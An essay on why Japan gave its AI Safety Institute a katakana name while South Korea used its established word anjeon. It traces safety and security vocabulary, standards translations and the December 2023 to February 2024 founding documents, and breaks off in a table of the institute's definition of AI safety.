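# The Japanese and Korean names of the AI safety institutes

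## What the Japanese and Korean words for safety and security mean

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies how they can cause harm and develops ways to measure the danger. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan founded its own in February 2024, and South Korea opened one on 27 November 2024. In English both are called the "AI Safety Institute" of their country, but their Japanese and Korean names have almost nothing in common. Japan spelled the English words "safety institute" by sound, although Japanese has had an ordinary word for safety for centuries. South Korea used its ordinary word for safety, which has the same Chinese origin as the Japanese one.

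The Japanese name is *AI sēfuti insutityūto* (AIセーフティ・インスティテュート), in which *sēfuti* is "safety" and *insutityūto* is "institute". The Korean name is *ingong jineung anjeon yeonguso* (인공지능안전연구소), as given in the entry of that title in the OECD's database of national AI policies. *Ingong* means "artificial", *jineung* "intelligence", *anjeon* "safety", and *yeonguso* "research institute", literally a place (*so*) for research (*yeongu*). The short form is *AI anjeon yeonguso* (AI안전연구소). Each part of the Korean name has a Japanese counterpart based on the same Chinese characters, so a Japanese speaker could form *jinkō chinō anzen kenkyūjo* (人工知能安全研究所) from existing words.

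### Three layers of vocabulary

Japanese words fall into three layers. The oldest layer is the words people spoke before writing arrived from China. The second is words that came from Chinese or that Japanese writers coined from Chinese elements. The newest is loans from Western languages, nowadays mostly English. The idea of safety can be expressed with *yasuraka* (at ease, peaceful) from the first layer, *anzen* from the second and *sēfuti* from the third. Korean has the same three layers, and *anjeon*, like *anzen*, belongs to the Chinese one.

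Japanese writers put Western loans in katakana, a phonetic script used mainly for this purpose, and words like *anzen* in Chinese characters (安全), so a reader sees that a word is foreign before working out what it means. Koreans today write all three layers of their vocabulary in the same alphabet, hangul. If Seoul had spelled out "safety" as *seipeuti* (세이프티), the word would have sounded foreign but been written in the same alphabet as *anjeon* (안전).

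*Anzen* and *anjeon* are more accurately called "established" words than "native" ones, though "native" does little harm when the contrast is with a recent English loan. Kanoshima's *日本社会の「安全」の受け止め方の変化*, a study of how Japanese society has understood *anzen*, points out that the pronunciation alone shows the word is derived from Chinese. Kanoshima also checked historical dictionaries. The one for the eighth century has no headword in which the first character of *anzen* has its Chinese-style reading *an*, but it does have native words, such as *yasushi* (calm, easy) and *yasumu* (to rest), that scribes later wrote with that character. *Anzen* itself appears in the *Tale of the Heike*, from the early thirteenth century, where a character prays for the *anzen* of the realm. The word is therefore about as native to Japanese as "safety", which came from Old French, is to English.

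Kanoshima also reproduces the entry for *anzen* from the largest dictionary of Japanese. The first sense is the absence of danger. The second is having no fear of damage, breakage or theft, and in one example, from 1352, a man taking up a post as steward promises to plan for the *anzen* of an estate in case outlaw bands make trouble. In the entry's Chinese example, a man held his ground with armed followers and alone came through safe. *Anzen* has covered both accidents and hostile people for nearly seven centuries, though an English speaker might expect a different word for the latter.

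A third sense, calming the mind, has largely passed to a related word, *anshin* (安心), "peace of mind". Kanoshima notes that the two words are now often used together, as *anzen anshin* or in the reverse order. The pair is common in government slogans. In 2004 an official panel on science policy for an *anzen anshin* society defined *anzen* as an objective judgement that no harm is coming to people, communities or property, including intangible property. (JMTBA, the association of Japanese machine-tool builders, quotes the definition in its training slides.) Under this definition, *anshin* refers to how people feel about their safety.

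### Safety, information security and national security

| Meaning | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in general | *anzen* (安全); abstract noun *anzen-sei* (安全性) | *anjeon* (안전); abstract noun *anjeonseong* (안전성) |
| Peace of mind | *anshin* (安心) | *ansim* (안심) |
| Information security | *jōhō sekyuriti* (情報セキュリティ) | *boan* (보안), in full *jeongbo boan* (정보보안) |
| National security | *anzen hoshō* (安全保障) | *anbo* (안보) |

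The Japanese and Korean terms in the bottom row are more closely related than they look. The Japanese term for national security, *anzen hoshō*, literally means "guarantee of safety", from *anzen* (safety) and *hoshō* (guarantee). Korean has an exact counterpart, *anjeon bojang*, but in everyday use Koreans shorten it to its first and third syllables, *anbo*. (Japanese has the same short form, *anpo*, best known from the security treaty with the United States.) The everyday Korean word for national security therefore looks different from *anjeon*, the word for safety, while the Japanese term contains *anzen* in full.

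Japanese and Korean use the characters 保安 ("keep" and "calm") differently, so translating them by their shared form can mislead. Japanese reads them *hoan* and uses the word in the laws on mines and on high-pressure gas, whose usual English titles contain "safety". *Hoan* also covers the screening of passengers at airports. Korean reads them *boan*, and there the meaning has shifted towards protection against intruders and leaks, with passwords, firewalls and guarded doors. Korean computer departments use *boan* for work that Japanese ones would not call *hoan*. *Boan* can also refer to the security of the state. South Korea's National Security Act, which punishes activity against the state, has *boan* in its title rather than *anbo*.

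For computer security, Japanese tends to use the English loanword *sekyuriti*. In *情報セキュリティ・情報モラル教育に関わる日本語の用語の分析*, Hamada collected 564 different words on information security and online ethics from textbooks used in Japanese schools and universities, and found that a very high share were loanwords. Engineers who need to distinguish safety from security sometimes borrow both English words. In *安全の基本 in Society5.0*, a training course for makers of embedded systems, 小水 (2022) writes that more and more products have to achieve both *sēfuti* and *sekyuriti*. Yet the course uses *anzen* in its title and in its account of what a safe product is. This is only one set of slides, but in it *anzen* names the whole subject, while *sēfuti* is used alongside *sekyuriti*.

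When writers aren't contrasting safety with security, *anzen* still covers both. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) has a guideline on protecting the computer systems of ports. The entries in its glossary, *「港湾分野における情報セキュリティ確保に係る安全ガイドライン（第２版）」 専門用語集* (2025), deal with stolen logins and attacks on databases. The ministry titled the guideline an *anzen* guideline for securing *jōhō sekyuriti* (information security).

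### What the national language institute advised

The National Institute for Japanese Language (NINJAL), a public body, considered how to replace the loanword *sekyuriti* twenty years before anyone named an AI safety institute. It set up a committee on loanwords in August 2002. The project had the personal backing of the prime minister, Koizumi Junichirō, according to *大規模コーパスを活用した外来語表記のゆれの調査*, a study of how writers spell loanwords. The committee complained that ministries and newspapers were using many foreign words that many readers did not understand, apparently because the words were convenient for the writer. It took examples from white papers, municipal newsletters and the press, surveyed how many people understood each word, and proposed plainer replacements in four rounds. NINJAL's collected edition, *「外来語」言い換え提案* ("Proposals for rephrasing loanwords", 2006), covers 176 words.

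*Sekyuriti* is number 80 on the committee's list, and the committee's first choice of replacement is *anzen*. The committee explains the loanword as guarding *anzen* against crime and the like, so *anzen* also appears in the definition. It offers *anzen-sei*, *bōhan* (crime prevention) and *hoan* as alternatives. In compounds, *anzen* has to cover a wide range of meanings. The committee proposes a phrase meaning the *anzen-sei* of internet society for "cyber security", and *kokka anzen hoshō* for "national security", which is the usual term *anzen hoshō* with "state" in front.

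People used *sekyuriti* in writing about computer intrusions, airport checks, burglar-proof houses and the defence of the state. The committee warned that readers might find *anzen* too broad for some of these uses. For those, it suggested more exact terms, such as "intrusion prevention" or "keeping secrets". It did not want to eliminate the loanword, which it thought was settling into the language and often did no harm. Between half and three quarters of the public understood *sekyuriti*, though fewer than half of people aged 60 and over did.

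*Sēfuti* on its own is not among the 176. The nearest entry is "safety net", for which the committee proposes *anzenmō* (*anzen* "safety", *mō* "net"). It also offers *anzen hoshō seido*, which applies the term for national security to welfare payments and protection for bank deposits. A writer who followed the entries for "security" and "safety net" to the letter would turn "safety and security" into "*anzen* and *anzen*", losing a distinction that the English loans can carry.

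The committee's proposals were advice and did not forbid katakana names. The committee accepted that replacing a loanword for a specialist idea can blur the meaning, and in those cases it preferred to keep the loanword and add an explanation. Still, the proposals show that a public institute had tried to discourage the habit of writing an English word in katakana where *anzen* would do.

### How standards translate "safety"

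Engineers have settled on a definition of safety, which has official versions in Japanese and Korean. It comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, in which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC instruct their committees on how to write about safety. They define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The previous edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and 岸本 and 平井 (2015), in *ISO/IECガイド51における「安全」の定義の変更を巡って*, concluded that the meaning had apparently stayed the same.

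This definition treats safety as a matter of degree and doesn't mention an attacker. ISO and IEC add that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. They advise writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

The Japanese version is 日本工業標準調査会's *安全側面* (2015), a national industrial standard that adopts Guide 51 without changing its technical content. It uses *anzen* for "safety" in its title and headings. The first edition of the standard dates from 2004, so *anzen* had been the official engineering equivalent of "safety" for about twenty years when Japan founded its AI institute. Japan therefore did not choose *sēfuti* for lack of an authorised translation.

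Mukaidono (2025), in *ポジティブ安全学の発想*, criticizes the Japanese wording of the definition, which translates into English as "there being no intolerable risk". He prefers the English "freedom from" because he finds something positive in it, the idea that once the remaining risk is small enough, people knowingly accept it and go on to do what they wanted to do. He thinks the Japanese sentence keeps only the negative half of this meaning. He objects to the translation of "freedom", but accepts *anzen* for "safety" and proposes widening it to include health and well-being.

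Korean authors have translated the definition in more than one way. Lee's 2018 paper on food law, *식품위생법상 위해(危害)와 risk의 관계*, defines *anjeon* as a state without any risk that people cannot allow, and keeps "risk" as an English loanword, *riseukeu*. *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("Definition and scope of AI safety") is by 유, 노 and 조, one researcher from a government-backed software policy institute and two from South Korea's AI Safety Institute. It keeps "freedom from" and translates "risk" as *wiheom*, the everyday word for danger. Lee had objected to that translation because *wiheom* conveys neither probability nor severity.

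The difficult word for translators in both countries has been "risk". Lee reports that Japanese officials use the katakana word for it freely in manuals but keep it out of statutes, so food law uses a long compound in Chinese characters for "risk assessment", while the manuals use a half-English term. Lee wanted Korean law to adopt the loanword openly, since Korea's drafting rules allow it.

Lee worried more that ordinary Koreans take *anjeon* to mean no danger at all. In 2017 inspectors found insecticide in eggs. The government assessed the amounts and declared them safe, but this did little to reassure people who had heard only that there was poison in the eggs. Lee attributes this to an East Asian preference for absolute safety. One food scare is not enough evidence for such a broad claim, and ISO and IEC make the same complaint about the public in general.

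유 and their co-authors also list security separately from safety. Their glossary of international standards gives *anjeonseong* for safety and *boanseong* for security, which they define as the degree to which a system protects information and gives people only the access they are entitled to. They report that AI *boan* is used to mean protecting AI systems from cyberattacks and from leaks of their code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The two subjects still overlap. In discussing policy, they put the protection of data and models from cyberattack under AI *anjeon* in its narrow, technical sense. The broad sense of *anjeon* also includes malicious use, such as deepfake pornography and voice phishing.

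The meaning of the English word has also changed. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from a definition close to that of Guide 51 and argue that "safety", in talk about AI, has since spread to cover systemic injustice and human extinction as well as milder harms to mental well-being. A translator looking for an equivalent of the "safety" in "AI safety institute" therefore has to match a word whose users disagree about what it covers. Spelling out the English avoids this choice but gives a Japanese reader little help in guessing what the institute does.

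### Is English unusual in separating safety from security?

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on 14 February, the week Britain renamed its institute. It says English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security. Safety is about preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. The paper's only example from another language is Chinese, which uses *ānquán* for both. The same two characters are read *anzen* in Japanese and *anjeon* in Korean, so if the claim holds anywhere outside China, it should hold in Japan and Korea.

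The Center for AI Policy's claim is partly right, though the Center gave no count of languages to support "few". The most general word in Japanese covers both safety and security, as the steward's promise of 1352 and the ports guideline of 2025 show. The French title of Guide 51 has *sécurité* where the English has "safety". But a language with one broad word can still have ways to be exact. Even Chinese has *bǎo'ān*, written with the same characters as *hoan* and *boan*, for security guards and their work.

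Korean has separate, common words for safety (*anjeon*) and security (*boan*), and a third, *anbo*, for the security of the state. Japanese can also separate the ideas, but it does so with the loanword *sekyuriti* or with compounds such as *anzen hoshō* (national security) and *bōhan* (crime prevention). The broader Japanese word, *anzen*, can still cover both ideas even though these narrower terms exist.

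This difference matters when naming an institute. A Korean who reads *AI anjeon yeonguso* knows that the founders could have written *AI boan yeonguso* instead. The Japanese equivalent, *AI anzen kenkyūjo*, would have left open whether the institute dealt with faulty systems, hackers or both. *AI sēfuti* is less ambiguous, at least for readers who know the English words "safety" and "security". This is an inference from the vocabulary. It would be a good reason to choose katakana, but the dictionaries cannot show whether anyone chose it for that reason.

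## How Japan chose a katakana name, December 2023 to February 2024

Japanese officials had to translate the "safety" in British AI policy before they had their own institute to name. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted an AI Safety Summit at the start of November 2023 and announced Britain's institute there. On 7 November, in a note on a G7 statement about AI (2023), Japan's foreign and communications ministries called the summit the *AI anzen-sei samitto* (AI安全性サミット). *Samitto* is the usual loanword for a meeting of leaders, but for "safety" the ministries used the established word, in its abstract form *anzen-sei*. Six weeks later, Japan's prime minister announced an institute whose name wrote the English word "safety" in katakana.

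### The ruling party's proposal

On 14 December the digital policy headquarters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (2023) released a short paper, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* ("Urgent proposal on ensuring the safety of AI and promoting its use"). It praised the government for its work on rules. As G7 chair that year, Japan had started the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on common rules for generative AI. But the party thought other countries were already looking beyond rule-making. It cited the British summit, the new American and British institutes, a guideline on secure AI development from government agencies in 18 countries, and an American executive order on AI.

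The party used the same name, *AI anzen kenkyūjo* (AI安全研究所, "AI safety research institute"), for the two foreign institutes and for the body it wanted in Japan. The second of its four requests, headed "Creation of an *AI anzen kenkyūjo*", asks the government to set one up quickly, across ministries, with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI technology. The institute would work with its American and British counterparts, draw up standards, study the *anzen-sei* of AI and train people to govern it. The other requests concerned guidelines for companies (with a view to legislation), money, and full-time staff for the government's AI teams.

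The translated name was a real option in December 2023, since members of the prime minister's party had used it for the British, American and future Japanese bodies. But it's also the translation most people would think of first, and the party probably gave it little thought. The paper doesn't show that anyone in government planned to use the name and then dropped it. The ministries may have been writing katakana in their drafts all along.

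In the same paper, the party wrote "secure" in katakana, as *sekyua*, in the title of the 18-country guideline, but it translated "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the title of the American order as *anshin, anzen* ("peace of mind, safety") and trustworthy. The party seems to have translated phrase by phrase, without a policy on loanwords.

Newspapers covered the plan before the official announcement. Nikkei Asia's *ChatGPT, other AI to be studied for military risk by new Japan body* (2023) reported on 15 December that the new body would look at AI security, including the military misuse of civilian technology. The next day, a headline in the Yomiuri newspaper announced a new organisation to ensure the *anzen-sei* of AI, in cooperation with the United States and Britain, but did not name the organisation. The headline survives in a blog's list of links called *AI Safety Institute*.

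### Kishida's announcement

The AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts chaired by Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo, held its seventh meeting at the prime minister's office on 21 December. It lasted 25 minutes, according to the minutes (2023). The agenda covered the Hiroshima process, a draft guideline for businesses and the council's tasks for the coming year, but not a new institute. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced the institute in his closing remarks, after the members had spoken, so nobody at the meeting had an opportunity to discuss the name.

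In the minutes, Kishida says the government will found the AIセーフティー・インスティテュート (*AI sēfutī insutityūto*) in about January. The later official name omits the mark that lengthens the last vowel of *sēfutī*. Japanese writers vary in whether they add this mark to English words of this kind, and engineers often leave it out. Because Kishida was speaking, the mark only shows how somebody typed up his speech. In *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて*, a set of slides by the institute's director, Murakami (村上, 2025) restores the mark and drops the dot between the words. Perhaps people were spelling out a familiar English phrase each time they wrote it.

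Kishida used *anzen-sei* three times just before giving the name. He said that international awareness of the *anzen-sei* of AI was growing, and that Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it. He concluded that Japan needed a body to work with them, research ways to evaluate *anzen-sei* and write standards. He did not explain why the institute would be called *sēfutī insutityūto*.

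The change of word is lost in English. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* quotes Kishida on "AI safety" and then names the "AI safety institute", so he appears to have used one term throughout. It also lists the institute's expected tasks, which were to help develop software for assessing risks, accredit AI companies and coordinate with the Americans and the British.

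Like Kishida, one council member, whom the minutes do not identify, used the katakana word, speaking of having attended the British *AI sēfuti samitto*. The ministries had written *anzen-sei* for the same event in November. People close to AI policy were therefore using both versions of "AI safety", and the council's minutes contain both without comment.

### The founding and the first meeting

The institute opened on 14 February 2024, a few weeks after its January target. It was based at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry, METI. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the English version of a joint release with the Cabinet Office and IPA, attributed the launch to growing international interest in AI safety and gave the institute three provisional tasks: work on standards for evaluating AI safety, work on evaluation methods,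 and cooperation with similar institutes abroad. The director was Murakami Akiko, a former AI researcher at IBM Japan who kept her job as a digital executive at an insurance company.

Ministries and agencies first met to discuss the institute on 29 February. According to the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) minutes, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024), the science minister, Takaichi Sanae, opened by noting the rising interest in the *anzen-sei* of AI. She gave the institute's full name once and said she would call it AISI from then on. Murakami told the meeting that the *anzen-sei* of AI had mattered to her in her work as a researcher, a developer and a corporate user. Both speakers used katakana for the institute and the established word, *anzen-sei*, for its subject.

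The abbreviation AISI caught on. In its June 2024 slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, AISI Japan asks readers to pronounce it *eishī*.

*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024) ("On the future activities of the AISI"), the slides that the Cabinet Office and IPA prepared for the February meeting, comes closest to explaining the name. It states that Japan had founded an *AI sēfuti insutityūto* "as in the United States and Britain". It also uses the katakana name for the foreign institutes, which the party had called *AI anzen kenkyūjo* in December. One sentence reports that Sunak used the *AI anzen-sei samitto* to announce plans for an *AI sēfuti insutityūto*. The officials translated the English word "Safety" in the summit's name but spelled it by sound in the institute's.

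Neither the council's minutes, METI's release, nor the slides and minutes of 29 February contain a reason for choosing a katakana name, and no explanation has come to light from debates in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Someone may have given a reason at a press conference or in an internal paper. More than two years later, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office (内閣府) plan for strengthening the institute, traced the founding to Kishida's instruction at the December meeting. It listed the official names in Japanese and English but did not mention who had chosen them. Any explanation of the motive is therefore an inference, and four seem worth testing.

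### Too close to national security?

The founders might have wanted to keep *anzen* out of the institute's name because the word is also part of *anzen hoshō* (national security). The party had put national security first in its list of the expertise the institute would need, and Nikkei Asia's headline was about military risk. The terms of reference for the ministries' meetings (2024) list the National Security Secretariat, the defence ministry and the police among the members. A reader who saw *AI anzen* beside those names might well have thought of weapons.

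But the people involved kept using the word *anzen*. Kishida used *anzen-sei* three times while announcing the institute, in remarks that the government then published, and he would hardly have done so if the word had been awkward. The party that wanted national security experts on the staff saw no difficulty in the name *AI anzen kenkyūjo*. Takaichi told the February meeting that the institute's work mattered for the public's *anshin* and *anzen*, a pair familiar from government slogans. A few sentences earlier, she had mentioned the Munich Security Conference, whose Japanese name contains *anzen hoshō*.

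On 4 April 2024, shortly after the institute was founded, METI's Suga Chizuru joined Matsuo and Murakami in a round-table discussion for the magazine *Japan Spotlight*, published as *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024) ("Is AI humanity's enemy or friend?"). Suga headed a division in the bureau that handled METI's launch release. In her closing remarks she called the institute by its katakana name and described it as one of the most interesting moves Japan had made. She hoped people could use the label *AI anzen-sei* to mark out the areas where companies and government ought to cooperate, and that the institute would become a base for designing solutions together.

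The verb she used, *meiutsu*, means to present something under a title. A METI official was therefore saying that the institute's work was presented under the name *AI anzen-sei*, two months after the government had officially named the institute something else. She evidently did not find the established word embarrassing. The moderator, Toyoda Masakazu, was also relaxed about vocabulary, introducing Murakami as someone who looked after the *anzen* side of AI and later describing her job as ensuring *sēfuti*.

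Wariness of the word *anzen* would not explain the choice of katakana. Officials may have been wary of *anzen* but happy with the abstract noun *anzen-sei*, which does not occur in the term for national security. In that case, the founders could have written *AI anzen-sei kenkyūjo*, just as the ministries had written *AI anzen-sei samitto*.

The names of existing institutes are also evidence against the theory. Japan has a *Rōdō Anzen Eisei Sōgō Kenkyūjo*, which studies accidents and illness at work, and a *Kōtsū Anzen Kankyō Kenkyūjo*, which tests vehicles. Both names contain *anzen* and *kenkyūjo*, and neither suggests national defence. AI may have been a more sensitive subject in 2023 than workplace or vehicle safety, but *anzen* before *kenkyūjo* was an ordinary combination.

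The founders may also have chosen *sēfuti* to distinguish safety from computer security, since it pairs neatly with *sekyuriti*. IPA, the host agency, had long worked on computer security, and the blog's list of links includes an IPA page from the day after the launch titled "Security, safety for AI", with both words in katakana. However, the February slides use *anzen-sei* and *sekyuriti* for the same distinction, both in the list of what Britain's institute would concentrate on when evaluating AI systems and for a working group of the American institute's consortium.

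The slides are less successful at translating "safe, secure and trustworthy", a stock phrase of American AI policy at the time. In a quotation from the American commerce secretary, the phrase appears as *anshin, anzen* and trustworthy. In the description of another working group, it appears as *anzen*, "high in *anzen-sei*" and trustworthy, roughly "safe, very safe and trustworthy". This confusion probably does not explain the choice of *sēfuti*, because the institute already had its katakana name by then and the difficulty was with the word "secure".

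### Too little research for a *kenkyūjo*?

A *kenkyūjo* does research, but the Japanese institute was largely a coordinating body. Under the plan the Cabinet Office presented in February, a conference of ministries would set the government's policy, and a steering committee under the director would meet monthly to oversee the work. Five teams at IPA would serve as the secretariat. Existing research institutes would carry out related projects that the new institute could register and publicise as part of its programme.

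AISI Japan's first annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2024* (2025), describes the institute in similar terms. It lists three roles: supporting the government, acting as a hub for Japanese work on AI safety, and cooperating with institutes abroad. It calls the institute a "virtual organisation" and says that acting quickly is hard because the many partner bodies each have their own rules for handling information. In January 2025 the institute had about 30 people, some of them part-time, compared with about 60 at the American institute and 100 at the British one.

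The wording of the official tasks also fits this explanation. Kishida had said in December that the institute would do research (*kenkyū*) on evaluation methods. The February slides instead use *kentō* (considering or examining) for this task, and the other tasks involve *chōsa* (surveys and investigations). The same slides use *kenkyū* for the British institute, which was to do basic research on AI safety. A close reader of the Japanese would expect the Tokyo institute to have a smaller scientific ambition than the London one.

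The order of events counts against this theory, because Kishida used the katakana name in December, while he was still promising research. If the government lowered its ambitions, it did so after choosing the name. The party's proposal also counts against the theory. It described a cross-ministry body that would write standards and train people as well as do research, and it used the word *kenkyūjo* for that body, so the word evidently did not have to mean a dedicated research laboratory.

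Murakami's title makes the avoidance of *kenkyūjo* look even less deliberate. She is the institute's *shochō* (所長), the head of a *sho*, which is written with the same character as the final *jo* in *kenkyūjo*. The head of the National Institute of Informatics, which is a *kenkyūjo*, has the same title in the February meeting's attendance list. Other kinds of office also have a *shochō*, but a government anxious not to suggest a research institute could have chosen a different title.

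Avoiding *kenkyūjo* might explain why the founders looked for another word for "institute", but it can't explain why they also gave up *anzen*, the ordinary word for "safety". They could have combined *anzen* with a different word for the organisation. *Kikō* (機構), "organisation", is the last word in IPA's Japanese name. *Sentā* ("centre") is a loanword that every Japanese reader knows, and the secretariat sits within an IPA department called a *sentā*. The name *AI anzen sentā* would have been easy to understand and would not have implied that the body did research.

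### The ministries' habit of katakana

The founders may simply have named the institute the way Japanese ministries name new things, without trying to avoid anything. The names of the bodies that joined the February meeting show how common the practice is.

| Body | Japanese name | Words in katakana | Words in Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Agency | デジタル庁 (*Dejitaru-chō*) | digital | agency |
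| The Cabinet's cybersecurity centre at the time | 内閣サイバーセキュリティセンター (*Naikaku saibā sekyuriti sentā*) | cyber, security, centre | Cabinet |
| Cyber bureau of the national police | サイバー警察局 (*Saibā keisatsu-kyoku*) | cyber | police, bureau |
| National Institute of Informatics | 国立情報学研究所 (*Kokuritsu jōhōgaku kenkyūjo*) | none | all |
| National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology | 産業技術総合研究所 (*Sangyō gijutsu sōgō kenkyūjo*) | none | all |
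| AI Safety Institute | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (*AI sēfuti insutityūto*) | safety, institute | none |

The cybersecurity centre is the best precedent for the katakana name. The national language institute had recommended *anzen* as a replacement for *sekyuriti* in 2006, but the government still used the loanword in the centre's name in 2015, apparently without needing a special reason. Officials used to working with a *saibā sekyuriti sentā* would not have found *sēfuti* shocking.

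The Digital Agency is a weaker parallel than it first appears. *Dejitaru* is the only everyday Japanese word for "digital", so the agency's founders had no established alternative. They also kept *chō*, the normal ending for a government agency, which tells readers what sort of body it is. The police also named their cyber bureau by combining one loanword for the new subject with old words for everything else.

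Apart from the letters "AI", the AI institute's whole name is in katakana, which is true of no other body on the ministries' list. Even the cybersecurity centre has "Cabinet" in Chinese characters, and its third loanword is the familiar *sentā*. *Insutityūto* is much rarer than *sentā* in the names of public bodies. Three research institutes at the meeting have names ending in *kenkyūjo* instead.

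A general taste for katakana helps explain the name, since it may have made unfamiliar loanwords easier to accept. But it cannot explain why officials used two loanwords for this body when ordinary Japanese words were available, or why they went on writing *anzen-sei* for its subject. A taste strong enough to determine the name should have changed the word for the subject too.

### Matching the British and American titles

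The remaining explanation is that Japan copied the name of the British and American institutes. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) had set out the British body's plans in November 2023, and the American one had almost the same name. *AI sēfuti insutityūto* reproduces "AI Safety Institute" word for word. Kishida mentioned the two foreign bodies immediately before he announced Japan's, and he gave working with them as one reason for creating it. METI and the Cabinet Office both made international cooperation one of the Japanese institute's three tasks.

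Katakana was an odd choice, though, if the aim was for partners abroad to recognise the institute. An American official who cannot read Japanese would recognise neither セーフティ nor 安全. Foreigners know the institute by its English name, which a Japanese body can choose freely. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, is a *kenkyūjo* in Japanese. The cybersecurity centre's official English name was the National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity, which is far from a translation of its Japanese name. Japan could have used *AI anzen kenkyūjo* at home and "AI Safety Institute" abroad, as South Korea did with its own words nine months later.

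The abbreviation AISI doesn't settle why Japan chose a katakana name either, since an institute can have an English abbreviation without one. AISI comes from the English words, and it lets Japanese officials refer to the British, American and Japanese institutes in the same way. But IPA also goes by its English initials in Japan, and its full Japanese name is written entirely in Chinese characters.

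The name was also not much help to the Japanese public, since somebody who is uncomfortable with English will not get much from *sēfuti insutityūto*. At the April round table, Murakami said that Japanese users find it hard to accept tools in English even at work, and that many people lack confidence in the language. She was talking about software and competitiveness, and did not apply the point to her own institute.

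The katakana name could help only those Japanese officials, researchers and companies that already followed events in London and Washington. They could recognize the new body as Japan's counterpart to the British and American institutes. The February slides show all three side by side under the same katakana name. The party had also given the three institutes matching names, but by translating them. Matching the names therefore required katakana only if the officials treated "AI Safety Institute" as a proper name. Japanese writers usually spell foreign proper names by sound, including those of companies and people, even when the words would be easy to translate.

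This would explain the sentence about Sunak in the slides, where "safety" is *anzen-sei* in the summit's name and *sēfuti* in the institute's. Officials could treat "AI safety summit" as a description and translate it, but "AI Safety Institute" was the title of a new kind of organisation that Japan also wanted. Kishida made the same distinction in his video message to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, using *anzen-sei* for what the institute evaluates and putting its katakana name in quotation marks.

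This explanation fits the documents best of the four and requires the least planning, since nobody had to reject *anzen*. An official drafting Kishida's remarks could have written the English name in katakana because the British and Americans used that name for their institutes. Once the prime minister had said it, there was little reason to change it. The ministries' taste for loanwords might also have encouraged the drafter. This is a reconstruction, since the drafts and the drafter's identity are unknown, and a single internal memo could disprove it.

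The division between name and subject was never strict. The council member had already used *sēfuti* for the summit in December 2023, and AISI Japan's November 2024 account of its founding does too. The institute later made *AI sēfuti* a technical term with its own definition. The title of Murakami's October 2024 talk, *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介*, nevertheless uses *AI anzen-sei* for the subject and gives the institute's name in English letters. In a new proposal about the institute in December 2025, the Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters replaced *AI anzen kenkyūjo*, which it had used two years earlier, with the katakana name.

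## What Japan's institute has made the word sēfuti cover, 2024 to 2026

When Prime Minister Kishida addressed the AI summit in Seoul by video on 21 May 2024, the institute was three months old and had not yet published a definition of *AI sēfuti*. His message shows how he used the competing words before the institute made the loanword in its name a technical term.

### Kishida's message to the Seoul summit

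Kishida said that governments urgently needed international rules to reduce risks such as disinformation and bring about AI that is *anzen*, *anshin* and trustworthy. This was the slogan of the Hiroshima AI Process, "safe, secure and trustworthy" in English. He then described the G7's code of conduct for developers and a new "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions, and repeated the slogan as their shared goal. Both times, *anzen* and *anshin* describe the kind of AI that the public should get.

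He then said that the summit's work and the Hiroshima process complemented each other, and that developers would not follow the code of conduct without a deeper international discussion of the *anzen-sei* of AI. He used *anzen-sei* here for a subject that governments discuss.

After two sentences on Japan's new guidelines for businesses, Kishida said that Japan had founded the "AI sēfuti insutityūto" in February for the *anzen-sei hyōka* ("safety evaluation") of AI. He promised to work with partners abroad on compatible methods of *anzen-sei hyōka*. In the message, he used the established word to explain what the institute does and *sēfuti* only in its name.

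In September the institute gave the same activity a different name, *AI sēfuti hyōka*.

### The definition and its six elements

The institute published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) on 18 September 2024 and a slightly revised version 1.01 a week later. It wrote the guide for managers at companies that develop or provide AI systems. In version 1.01, *AI sēfuti* is a state in which, on the basis of a human-centred approach, a system has:

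- *anzen-sei* and fairness, to reduce the societal risks of using AI;
- privacy protection, to prevent improper use of personal information;
- *sekyuriti*, to deal with weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside;
- transparency, so that people can verify the system and receive suitable information about it.

The institute credits this wording to the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024. It adds in a footnote that societal risks include physical, psychological and economic ones, and cites the British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* for this point.

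The business guidelines contain ten principles, seven of which developers, providers and users of AI have to pursue together. The institute calls six of these seven the key elements of *AI sēfuti*. It leaves out the seventh, accountability, because it regards this as a matter of checking the other six and assigning responsibility for them. The key elements also exclude the other three principles, which are education, fair competition and innovation.

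The guide groups its suggested tests under "perspectives", such as the control of harmful output. The March 2025 edition has ten, and a table in the institute's English summary of that edition links each perspective to one or more elements.

| Key element | Japanese | What it requires | Perspectives linked to it (of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness | *ningen chūshin* (人間中心) | Respect human rights and extend people's abilities | 4 |
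| Safety | *anzen-sei* (安全性) | Do no harm to life, body, property, mind or the environment | 5 |
| Fairness | *kōhei-sei* (公平性) | Try to remove unjust bias and discrimination | 3 |
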